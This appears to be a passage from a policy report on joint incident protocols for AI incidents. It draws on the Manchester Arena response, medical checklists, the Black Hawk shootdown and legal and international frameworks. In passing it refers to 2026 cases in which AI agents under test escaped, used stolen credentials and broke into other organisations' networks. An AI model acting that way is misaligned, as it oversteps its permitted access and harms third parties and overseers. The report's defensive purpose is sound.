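These tools match the problems found in the research quite closely. The METHANE headings make a sender supply what the receiver needs instead of assuming that the receiver already knows it. A short version for AI incidents would be easy to write, with headings for the systems reached, the credentials used and whether the agents are still running. The joint decision model gives commanders a way to move on from gathering information. Standing in the same place helps commanders most in reaching a common understanding, because each can hear what the others hear.

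Pollock warned that changing procedures would not be enough without a change in culture, attitudes and beliefs. *The psychology of interoperability* similarly argues, citing earlier work, that telling responders to cooperate better does not change how they normally work.

### Manchester Arena, 22 May 2017

At 22:31, at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer outside the main doors. JESIP had launched five years earlier. The emergency services had plans for a terrorist attack, and their commanders were supposed to have trained on the joint principles. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, said that JESIP "almost completely failed", according to Professional Security.

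In the response to the Manchester Arena bombing, individual services did parts of their own work well, and the problems were mostly in communication between them. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that armed police arrived quickly, established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room and guarded its entrances. The ambulance service's draft plan for spreading casualties among hospitals also worked.

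The emergency services responding to the Manchester Arena bombing never agreed on a meeting point. At 22:50 a paramedic at the scene told ambulance control to send every ambulance to Hunts Bank, a street beside the arena. In the same minute a police officer advised him to send paramedics to the station's booking office, and a senior ambulance colleague told control to keep using Manchester Central Fire Station. Fire crews from that fire station were meanwhile on their way to another, Philips Park. Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry* reports that the fire engines waited at a station three miles away, and that an expert witness called the failure to agree quickly on a meeting point one of the commanders' major failings.

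The table follows the information through the night. Most of it comes from the Inquiry's chronology.

| Time | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 22:54 | A paramedic sent a METHANE report to ambulance control; the first fire engine reached Philips Park | The fire service had nobody at the scene |
| 22:58 | A British Transport Police sergeant sent a METHANE report to his own force | A single report that all services could use |
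| 23:15 | At police headquarters, a police commander told his ambulance counterpart that a suicide bomber was responsible and that this was not a shooting | No fire officer was in the room |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty left the City Room | No fire engine had arrived |
| 23:58 | Police operators tried a shared radio channel, and the fire control room answered | Nearly an hour and a half had passed since the explosion |
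| 00:36 | The first fire engine reached the arena complex | Fire crews had missed the evacuation of the City Room by 57 minutes |

People used the METHANE format here, but they sent each report to their own control room. They were therefore using a format meant for sharing information between services to report upwards within their own. According to ASIS's *Manchester Inquiry*, control rooms telephoned each other instead of using one radio channel.

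The same thing happened with information that was more dangerous to miss. Greater Manchester Police declared Operation Plato, the code name for the response to a suspected roaming attack by armed terrorists. The duty officer who ran the early police response did not tell the other services. At 00:15 a police commander told a fire officer at police headquarters about the declaration. In the same minute, another fire officer asked his own control room whether the police had declared Operation Plato and was told they had not. The ambulance commander at the scene learned of the declaration at 00:54.

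Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists this silence among the main failings, along with the lack of a forward command post. The duty officer was also the fire and ambulance services' required contact, and they couldn't get through to him. A procedure that routes everything through one busy person can fail even if everyone follows it.

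Sharing information about risk would have helped most. Unarmed police were already working in the City Room without special protection, and their commander there correctly judged it safe enough for other rescuers to join them, but nobody asked for his assessment. The only paramedic in the room for the first 44 minutes thought the same. Fire commanders elsewhere were deciding whether to send crews forward, but they had not heard from either man.

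The fire commanders' delay looks like decision inertia, although the fit is imperfect. In Alison and Power's account, people delay by seeking information they do not need, but the commanders badly needed more information, and it existed a few miles away. Their caution was partly reasonable given what they knew, so the failure to share information seems more important than any reluctance to decide. Saunders found that the firefighters themselves were not risk averse. Many were angry and ashamed that they had missed the rescue.

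Most people from the other services didn't notice that the fire service was absent, which may be the most telling detail. Firefighters had proper stretchers, while police officers, arena staff and members of the public were carrying casualties out on advertising boards and crowd barriers. Each of the other services was absorbed in its own part of the rescue and had a poor idea of what the fire service could do. This is close to what Heath and Staudenmayer describe.

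The Inquiry concluded that, with a better emergency response, one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived, and that there was a remote possibility that another, Saffie-Rose Roussos, would have. These findings concern the whole response, including the shortage of paramedics in the City Room, so they do not isolate the effect of poor coordination. Russel, who later became chief of the fire service, nonetheless accepted in *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* that there had been "a complete failure in multi-agency working".

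### What better documents could have changed in Manchester

Saunders reported that some responders did not know the services' plans. Some plans were unclear, people misunderstood others that were clear, and those who did understand a plan didn't always carry it out. Better drafting would fix only the unclear plans and perhaps some of the misunderstandings. ASIS also reports that many of the failures had appeared in earlier emergencies or exercises, so the services had had chances to find them.

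Some of the Inquiry's recommendations are nevertheless rules that can be written down, and several would carry over to AI incidents with little effort. Anyone passing on an update should first ask when the other person last received one. Two police forces that share a site should agree beforehand which of them leads. In Manchester the forces settled this at 01:16, two hours and 45 minutes after the explosion. The Inquiry also asked national bodies to consider a rule that commanders follow the critical decisions of the commander whom the issue most directly concerns, unless they have a good reason not to. That falls short of unified command, in which one group sets objectives for everyone.

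Another recommendation is that the fire control room should consider assigning one operator solely to listen to the shared channel and another to act as the fire service's point of contact. According to Professional Security, by the time of the report the services had set up a round-the-clock radio channel linking them and their control rooms. A permanent channel is better than an instruction to open one, because nobody has to remember to open it during the first ten minutes.

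Documents would have done less to improve supervision. Almost all the senior commanders who gave evidence said it was not their job to check that subordinates had done what they should. A checklist can prompt a commander to ask whether the duty officer has told the ambulance service about Operation Plato, but it does not help if the commander thinks that asking would be an insult.

During the hearings Saunders suggested abandoning JESIP. Witnesses persuaded him that its principles were still the best way to get injured people treated quickly, and he asked for more practice and better training instead. The witnesses were giving their professional opinion, and nobody could compare Manchester with a similar attack handled under a different doctrine. The Inquiry therefore provides strong evidence that a joint doctrine can be in place and still fail, but much weaker evidence about how much it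 helps when people follow it.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Police, fire and ambulance crews share a public mission and do not compete for customers, whereas AI developers compete with each other and outside evaluators depend on them for income. The handbook chapter *Coordination* notes that differing missions and imbalances of power complicate work between organisations and can erode their desire to cooperate. Some coordination failures between AI companies will therefore happen because the companies lack the motivation to cooperate, and research on well-meaning rescuers is of little use for understanding those failures.

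Despite their public mission, the Manchester services were not always candid. Saunders criticised some of them for insisting that everything they did was correct and for blaming others. Greater Manchester Police wrongly told an earlier review that its duty officer had informed the other services about Operation Plato, although the chief constable was repeating in good faith what others had told him. A developer that California is suing over its agents has at least as much reason to be defensive as these public bodies, which had no commercial rivals.

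The emergency services also know each other, since they work the same streets and can hold joint exercises. The invented Irish hospital supplier had never heard of the evaluator whose test reached it. JESIP's main remedy, getting commanders into one place, has no direct equivalent when the parties are in Dublin and San Francisco. A standing video call would be the closest substitute, but somebody must first know whom to invite.

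The largest difference is that the emergency services in Manchester all knew they were responding to the same incident, even though they disagreed about where to meet and what the danger was. On 17 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face did not yet know that they shared an incident. JESIP was written for people who already know they share an emergency, so an AI protocol would also need to give strangers a routine way to compare traces before they have any reason to think the traces match.

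In other respects, OpenAI and Hugging Face had an easier task than the rescuers in Manchester. They had days rather than minutes, and they needed to exchange only a few stolen credentials and the name of a server. Comparing such exact details takes much less shared judgement than deciding whether a bombed foyer is safe to enter.

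## Whether written procedures improve joint operations

Medicine offers better evidence than Manchester about how much a procedure helps when people follow it. Hospitals do the same tasks thousands of times, so researchers can count missed steps, errors and deaths with and without a written procedure. The best-known procedures are checklists, which a team reads aloud or ticks off at a set moment. Others are scripts for passing information from one doctor to the next.

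The people in these medical studies mostly share an employer and a building, and they all want the patient to recover. An AI developer and a company that its agents have broken into share much less. A written procedure might therefore help them less, or it might help them more because they start with no common habits. The studies are most useful for learning what else has to be in place before a document changes what people do.

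### Checklists in simulated emergencies

Cardiac arrest during surgery is familiar to a large hospital but rare for any one nurse or surgeon. Researchers mostly study such crises in simulation because they cannot schedule real ones. In the best-known trial, 17 operating-room teams from three institutions worked through 106 simulated crises. Each team had crisis checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and relied on memory for the rest. The teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using the checklists.

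*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a later study, cites that result and two similar ones. In a simulated intensive care unit, teams with a checklist completed nine key items, compared with seven for teams without one. On a simulated surgical ward, the share of critical steps that teams missed fell from 33 to 10 per cent.

Because every operating-room team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the gap. But the trial counted steps, and nobody knows how many real patients those steps would have saved. The checklists were also within easy reach, whereas in a real emergency somebody has to remember that a checklist exists, find it and open it.

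A randomised trial closer to ordinary work was less encouraging. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* tested primary care staff with simulated emergencies in their own workplaces and found that checklists had no significant effect on the care they gave. Staff failed to use an adrenaline auto-injector correctly in 76 per cent of instances. An instruction to give adrenaline is of little use to someone who can't use the injector. Similarly, an instruction to "halt the agents" helps only if the engineer on call has the access to do it and has done it before.

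### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before surgery. Others require the team to talk to each other. Everyone states their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention what could go wrong.

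*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported large improvements after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. Thousands of hospitals adopted it. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used it and published the figures. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) could therefore examine what happened when almost every hospital in the province adopted it within about two years.

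| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Source of the complication figures | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative records |
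| Support for the hospitals | A local project leader, training and a visit from the main investigators | Guidance materials, but no required team training |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have helped there. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are consistent with anything from odds of death a fifth lower to odds 3 per cent higher. They are strong evidence against an effect large enough to halve deaths. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the patients who had surgery after the checklist was introduced.

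One explanation is that the eight-hospital study overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after, with no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Hospitals that improve are also more likely to publish. At the four sites in rich countries, which are the fairest comparison with Ontario, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Complications at those sites did fall significantly, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent.

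Atul Gawande, a surgeon who co-wrote the eight-hospital study, defended the checklist. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The challenge of change*, he objected that the Ontario study may have had too few operations, cases that were not complex enough and too short a follow-up. His objection about complexity is reasonable, since about 60 per cent of the Ontario patients had day surgery and about a fifth of the operations were on eyes. However, Urbach and colleagues also analysed emergency operations separately, where more than 4 per cent of patients died, and again found no significant improvement. Longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results.

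Another possibility is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing what they described. Hospitals in the province reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubts self-reports of full compliance. The eight-hospital study supports his doubt. Even with trained teams and a researcher on site, the share of patients who received all six safety measures it tracked rose only from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. Ontario's hospitals are unlikely to have done so much better on their own.

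Many people also attribute Ontario's smaller effect to a lack of training. Most studies that found large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not require. But 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using some special intervention or educational programme. If training explains the difference, its quality must have mattered more than whether a hospital offered it, and the study did not measure quality.

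Weak use of the checklist and an inflated original result probably both contributed, and the data cannot separate their effects. Either explanation is a reason for regulators not to rely on the percentage of AI incidents that developers say they handled under the protocol, which will probably be high. A regulator would learn more by reading a sample of the actual messages and checking when the other party replied.

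### Handing over information between doctors

The handover of patients at a change of shift is closer to the problem of an AI protocol, because the task is to give somebody else the facts they need to act. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced a standard format in the children's units of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Its name, I-PASS, stands for the parts of each handover:

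- Illness severity: how sick the patient is
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the plan is
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do then
- Synthesis by receiver: the next doctor repeats the main points back

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. Errors that harmed a patient fell 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The format barely lengthened the discussion of each patient, which took 2.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 before.

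This was another before-and-after comparison, but better than most. Harm that no doctor could have prevented stayed about the same, as would be expected if the change in handovers caused the improvement. The doctors who classified each incident did not know whether it happened before or after the change. Written and spoken handovers became more complete over the same period.

Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors, although their handovers improved too. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed, while errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which may partly reflect how staff recorded errors. Without that category the overall fall would still be about 21 per cent, so the main finding does not depend on it.

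Besides getting a form, the doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, senior staff watched them and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters. The study cannot separate the effect of the format from the effects of the training, feedback and campaign. It does show that compulsion alone didn't cause Ontario's disappointing result, because residents in the nine hospitals also had to use I-PASS.

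Having the receiver repeat the main points is the part of I-PASS that would transfer best to AI incidents. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours. If both sides had expected the receiver to repeat the main points within, say, an hour, OpenAI would have known to try another route when no reply came. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors had similar training and usually the same patient records, whereas OpenAI and Services Australia had never worked out what information each would need from the other.

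### The Israeli–Jordanian rescue exercise

Evidence from separate organisations is much thinner. In November 2012, emergency responders from Israel and Jordan rehearsed their response to an earthquake on a university campus. *The Race to Save Lives* (Simon, Adini and colleagues, 2014) describes how two teams of eight, each with members from both countries, searched for 22 students playing casualties. One team used radio, mobile phones and a walkie-talkie app, while the other could also use Facebook and Twitter.

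The team with social media found 21 of the 22 casualties (95.45 per cent), and the other team found 19 of the same 22 (86.36 per cent). According to the paper's abstract, the social media team found "significantly more", but the significance test comparing the teams (p = 0.011) was on the time they took. Both teams missed the same student, two students were found only by the social media team, and none were found only by the other team. An exact test on that difference gives p = 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

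The difference in speed is more convincing. The social media team took 27.2 minutes on average to reach a casualty, compared with 40.0 minutes for the other team. But each team searched only once, so a better leader or a lucky choice of building could have shortened all of a team's times. The faster team also had more information, as well as more ways to share it, because the organisers posted clues about the casualties' locations on Facebook and Twitter, and casualties with smartphones could post photographs.

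Simon and colleagues tried to test a written procedure for using social media after an earthquake. Their exercise could not test it because, by their own account, the teams differed only in their access to social media. Testing the procedure would have required a third team with Facebook and Twitter but no written instructions for using them. The result modestly supports the idea that responders work faster when they share a channel and receive useful information through it.

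### Simon's argument for a procedure built by consensus

Simon, who led that exercise, cites it to support the consensus procedure he proposed for AI incidents in September 2026. He argues that crisis responders faced the same problem when channels and organisations multiplied, and dealt with it by writing procedures together.

Simon's evidence that the organisations failed to coordinate in 2026 is mostly about access and publicity. Outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could redact what they wrote, the fullest records remain sealed, and the public learned of the incidents late. OpenAI has since published its own disclosure framework, which Simon rightly distinguishes from a standard that several organisations adopt. But a company may keep its records sealed to protect itself, and a procedure that needs its consent could not force it to open them. The four days between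 Hugging Face's announcement and the discovery of the matching credentials support his case better, because both companies would have wanted to find the connection.

He also writes that coordination in emergencies became impossible without an agreed procedure. That is too strong, because much of his own paper describes crowds that improvise coordination after their usual channels fail. OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually found each other without a joint protocol, but slowly and partly by accident, which is reason enough to want one.

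The claim that crisis responders have "already solved" this problem once is the weakest part of the argument. Israelis and Jordanians agreed on a joint procedure and rehearsed for an earthquake, which was an achievement, but Simon cites no real earthquake in which the procedure worked. His other precedent is an article he wrote with a colleague about large cyberattacks on states. It recommends a coordinating authority, shared evidence and standing arrangements between public and private bodies, but recommending these measures does not show that they work.

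These studies also do not compare a procedure that its users wrote together with one that an authority imposed. The eight hospitals adapted the surgical checklist to their own routines, which may have helped, but I-PASS reduced errors with a common format that residents had to use. The better argument for consensus is that no single authority can give orders to a developer in California, a cloud provider and a regulator in Dublin, so a procedure covering all of them needs their agreement. However, any party can withhold its agreement until the others remove the duty it dislikes most.

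Simon's list of parties leaves out affected organisations, although Hugging Face and Services Australia held evidence that OpenAI lacked. The preserved record and access terms he proposes would help investigators after an incident, and a clear definition of a reportable incident might prompt an earlier warning. None of these measures would establish who may stop a test or give two companies a routine for comparing stolen credentials. His proposal is worth trying, but there is much less evidence that it works than he suggests.

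### Plans that reassure, and practice that drifts

Some researchers doubt that more written procedures would help. The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations often write plans for disasters they have little idea how to control. He called these plans "fantasy documents", and his examples include plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Such plans persuade regulators and the public that somebody is in control, and organisations often support them by comparing an unfamiliar disaster with a familiar one.

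Clarke's criticism applies to an AI protocol that borrows from fire brigades and operating theatres, and it is strongest where nobody has relevant experience. A protocol that promised to contain agents spreading across several cloud providers would deserve suspicion unless somebody had shown that the parties could do it. A promise to exchange server names and credentials deserves less suspicion, because companies have already done so in a real incident. Drafters can test each promise by asking who has carried it out and when. A signed protocol full of untested promises could do harm if it made a regulator less inclined to ask questions.

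Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a disaster in an operation that had plenty of rules. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an Air Force radar plane was responsible for controlling the airspace and had been in contact with the helicopters. The written orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered. In practice, Army helicopters often went in first, and they stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters.

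Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written rules "practical drift". Each unit's habits suited its own work and caused no trouble while the units operated separately. When they had to act together, the fighter pilots relied on the written orders and expected no friendly helicopters in the area. A rule that one unit has quietly abandoned can be more dangerous than no rule, because other units may still rely on it.

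Joint AI protocols are very vulnerable to this kind of drift because the parties may go months without using them together. Suppose a cloud provider replaces its emergency phone line with a ticket system and tells its own customers but not the evaluator, whose copy of the protocol still has the old number. Nobody has behaved badly, but the error goes unnoticed until agents are loose in another company's network. Snook's study is a single case reconstructed with hindsight, so it can't show how often drift leads to disaster. But the mechanism is easy to recognise, and guarding against it is much less trouble than discovering it during an incident.

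Andrew Hale and David Borys's *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) contrasts two models of how strict rules should be. One treats rules as fixed commands that experts write in advance, so that any departure is a violation. The other treats them as aids to judgement that skilled workers adapt to the situation. Hale and Borys see strengths in each and stress that organisations must keep monitoring and revising their rules. Fixed commands suit people who lack experience or time, but they fail in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee. Flexible rules work better in those situations, though they leave outsiders less sure of what anyone will do.

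### Features the evidence favours

The evidence supports short instructions for a particular moment more strongly than it supports long plans. The surgical pauses and the crisis checklists both set out what a team should do at that moment. An AI version might be a single page that an engineer opens when agents reach a network outside the test, listing the steps and phone numbers and omitting the parties' shared values. The simulation trials give reason to expect that an engineer using such a page would miss fewer steps, provided that the engineer is able to carry out those steps.

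There is also good evidence for a fixed message format, especially one that requires the receiver to repeat the main points. The evidence comes mainly from one large study within hospitals, which combined the format with training, observation and feedback. Parties that adopt only the format would be using something the study did not test. Some sites would probably also see no benefit, as happened in three of the nine hospitals.

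The Ontario figures and the Black Hawk case both support checks by someone other than the users of a procedure. An outsider who calls the emergency number every few months would discover if it was outdated, which a signed statement of compliance would not reveal. A party that needs to depart from the protocol should tell the others, because they may be relying on the written version. The evidence for these checks is less direct, since neither case included a comparison of organisations with and without them.

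Hale and Borys's two models suit different parts of an incident. Investigation needs judgement, because nobody can predict what the agents will have done. A fixed command, such as a rule to pause the test, suits the first alarm better, because OpenAI's on-call staff used their judgement in June and let the test continue. Under such a rule, a developer would lose some test time whenever the alarm was false, and the parties would have to accept that in advance.

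## Choosing the parties and the legal form

A rule to pause a test at the first alarm binds only the organisations that have accepted it. Before writing any operational steps, the drafters therefore have to decide who the parties are, what kind of legal document will bind them, and how it will work across borders.

### Core members and late joiners

An organisation should be a core signatory if it is likely to be involved in many incidents and can do something the others cannot. The large developers and cloud providers qualify, as do evaluators that test for several developers and the authorities they would contact. In the Irish case, every party except the hospital supplier could have signed long before the incident.

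If five developers each make a separate agreement with each of six authorities, they need 5 × 6 = 30 agreements, whereas a single text signed by all of them needs 11 signatures. A sixth developer would add six agreements under the first approach and one signature under the second. The 30 agreements would also leave the developers with no arrangement among themselves. Linking every pair of the 11 parties would take 11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55 agreements.

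One text is also easier to maintain. An authority that changes its emergency number updates one annex instead of five agreements. But any of 11 organisations can hold out for changes to a single text, which may end up containing only what the most reluctant one will accept.

Modules can reduce that problem. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that governments prepare modular agreements before an AI crisis, with the scope and main duties fixed and the rest adaptable. It points to a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The same design can be used for incident protocols, although that example concerns the speed of treaty-making rather than emergency response. Every signatory could accept the rules on contacts, first notices and saving logs, while only cloud providers accept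 the module on isolating machines.

Governments have to decide which agency signs. A single lead agency per country would save developers from calling several offices, provided a named official there must inform the others. US agencies already bring together the owners and operators of individual sectors, such as energy or health care, and could represent organisations too numerous to sign individually. Chatham House proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises because they have technical staff and existing agreements with developers.

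The hospital supplier would join only when an incident affected it. A single page of terms would be enough to name its contact, set a time limit on confidentiality and give it access to records of what the agents did in its systems. The developer should send the first notice without conditions, because a supplier that must sign a non-disclosure agreement before learning that agents are in its network will lose hours to legal review and may reasonably refuse to sign. The terms should not require the supplier to give up its right to sue or to call the police.

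Some organisations will never sign a protocol but still need warnings about incidents. The national cyber authority can pass on server names and stolen credentials to them without identifying who supplied the information. It must agree beforehand to do this, including at weekends and for organisations it has no existing relationship with.

### What each legal form can do

The table gives the usual position. National law and the wording of a particular document can change it.

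| Form | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Its signatories, usually without legal force | Days or weeks, if they agree | Nobody formally; the others can criticise or exclude a member |
| Contract clause | The companies that made the contract | At renewal, or earlier by agreement | Courts or arbitrators, if a party brings a claim |
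| Industry-body agreement | The body's members | Weeks or months, under its voting rules | The body, by suspension or expulsion |
| Licence condition | Every firm that needs the licence | Months, usually after consultation | The licensing authority, by fines or withdrawal |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope, willing or not | Usually years | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |

A memorandum suits details that change often, and public authorities can usually sign one without giving up any of their powers. But a company can ignore it when complying becomes expensive.

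Contracts are stronger, and the developer, the evaluator and the cloud provider already have them. Under California law, outsiders can also enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit. A Californian developer and its evaluator could promise each other to warn any organisation their test reaches, and state that the promise is for that organisation's benefit. A court would still have to decide whether the clause was meant to protect a particular organisation, and many companies would refuse to write such a clause for that reason.

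An industry body can move quickly, but the existing one for frontier developers has neither affected organisations nor regulators as members. Licence conditions would bind reluctant firms, but neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to train a model. The nearest substitute is a condition on government contracts or on access to publicly funded computers, which a developer can avoid by forgoing the contracts or the access.

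Only a statute can bind a developer that refuses to cooperate, but it can become outdated quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress to expand reporting of safety incidents. A protocol that copied the current bill would soon need amending. Statutes can also depend on less formal agreements. Under the coming US rule on cyber incidents, a company may report to another federal agency instead of CISA only if the two agencies have an information-sharing agreement, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

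A combination therefore looks best. A law or contract would oblige the organisation to take part, and a memorandum would set out the operational details, which the signatories could revise within a week. Until such a law exists, contracts can cover companies that already do business together, and everyone else will rely on goodwill.

### Competition law, confidentiality and privilege

Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and it can also apply to exchanges of information that let them predict each other's plans. A list of stolen credentials reveals almost nothing about those plans, but an engineer explaining an incident might easily mention the release date of an unfinished model, which reveals a lot. An agreement that all developers stop training whenever one of them has an incident would be riskier still, because it would limit what competitors produce. A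 cautious protocol would list the items members may exchange, send anything else through a neutral coordinator, and leave each developer to decide about its own training.

Chatham House suggests that companies commit to sharing information that has no implications for competition or national security. That limit is sensible for routine exchanges but too restrictive for an incident. How AI agents got out of a test is commercially sensitive and could help an attacker, but it may also be what the affected organisation most needs to know.

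In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal doubt about sharing technical details. Riley notes in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the act covers sharing among private companies as well as with the federal government. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, which is also exempt from antitrust law.

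The Act was in force at the start of December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and Congress has renewed it for short periods. The House of Representatives included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when MeriTalk published *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* in November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

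A lapse in the Act would not make sharing illegal. In 2014, before the Act existed, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Company lawyers would have more to check, however, and *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports warnings from industry groups and federal officials that firms would share less. The concern is believable, although some of those groups are lobbying for renewal. Members should agree in the protocol what they will do if the Act expires, such as sharing only a shorter list of items that their lawyers have already approved.

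The Act's reach is also limited, because Congress wrote it for cyber threat indicators, such as the signs and methods of a break-in. Server names and stolen credentials from an AI incident probably qualify. An agent's recorded reasoning may not, although investigators would want to read it to learn why the agent broke in.

Private contracts can block the same evidence. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's report on a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, concludes that confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and the companies using their models from seeing each other's data. Each can then plausibly claim that a problem began with the other. Contracts between developers, evaluators and cloud providers can easily be written to allow disclosure of incident records to affected organisations and authorities, and someone should check for such a clause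 before the next test begins.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold from an opponent in court certain communications with its lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. Sharing a document can weaken that protection. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on its data breach to customers suing it. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway, and noted that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

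The 2015 Act preserves privilege for material that companies give the federal government, but that provision does not cover material they give each other. Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by separating a shared set of documents, covering times, accounts, systems and actions, from a private set containing legal advice about who is to blame. A clause stating that a first notice is not an admission of fault would also help between signatories, though it could not stop an outsider from using the notice in court.

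### The regulator that helps and punishes

Companies know that an authority may help them contain an incident and then investigate them days later. The Future Society's report leaves open whether a disclosure should automatically bring regulatory consequences or only add to a record of evidence.

Companies are more likely to send early notices if those notices are protected, because a company that expects its first message to appear in a lawsuit has reason to delay it while lawyers remove useful details. American aviation has used this reasoning since the 1970s. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which passes the reports on without names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported promptly. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

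The objection is that a developer could deliberately make its worst evidence unusable by sending it to the regulator. Injured organisations might then struggle to prove their claims, and the regulator would know about dangerous conduct that it could not punish. Aviation offers only limited reassurance, because many of its reports concern small errors by individuals, and a developer facing a large lawsuit will care less than they do about a waived penalty.

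The UK took a middle course in 2023, when its National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations under attack, signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner, who can fine them for failing to protect personal data. The Centre promised not to pass on what an organisation tells it unless the organisation consents, and the Commissioner agreed to consider reducing penalties for organisations that seek the Centre's help.

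An AI protocol could copy this separation by sending first notices to a technical body with no power to fine. It should protect the notice but leave the underlying logs open to investigators and courts as usual. A company that sends a deliberately false notice should lose the protection. Some enforcement agencies will refuse even this, because they would be promising not to use information that another part of the government already holds.

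Politics in Washington will make American developers more careful about what they write down. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and they and outside groups have signalled that oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A bipartisan House group also plans to respond rapidly to AI failures and assess their causes. Its questions would go to the same engineers who were trying to stop the agents, so the protocol should name someone else to answer them.

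### Agreements between states

A company can promise to call another company abroad, but it cannot commit a foreign government to help. Existing arrangements in nuclear safety and banking, and the new channel between the United States and China, show what governments have been willing to agree to.

| Arrangement | What it settles in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Which releases a state must report, what the notice contains, whom to contact | The state responsible must recognise the release and admit it |
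| Joint radiation emergency plan of the international organisations | Which organisation does what in a response | It gives nobody new powers |
| Crisis agreements between bank supervisors | Which authorities cooperate over a bank and what they exchange | Each authority answers to its own government |
| US–China AI incident channel (announced 2026) | That each country can warn the other | No published threshold, staffing or duty to reply |

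Governments adopted the nuclear convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to promptly notify other states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of an accident whose radioactive release could affect safety in another country. The joint plan is an operational document for the international bodies involved, including the IAEA and the World Health Organization, each of which keeps its own mandate. The convention creates the duty to notify and the plan sets out the working details, and a similar combination would suit AI.

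In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported a release. The amounts were low, so it is arguable whether the convention required a notice. Scientists pooled their measurements and traced the probable source to the southern Urals in Russia, which denied responsibility. They could do this because the stations were already measuring the air and exchanging results. AI authorities could similarly compare traces from affected organisations without waiting for a developer to admit responsibility, but the traces would have to be in a comparable form.

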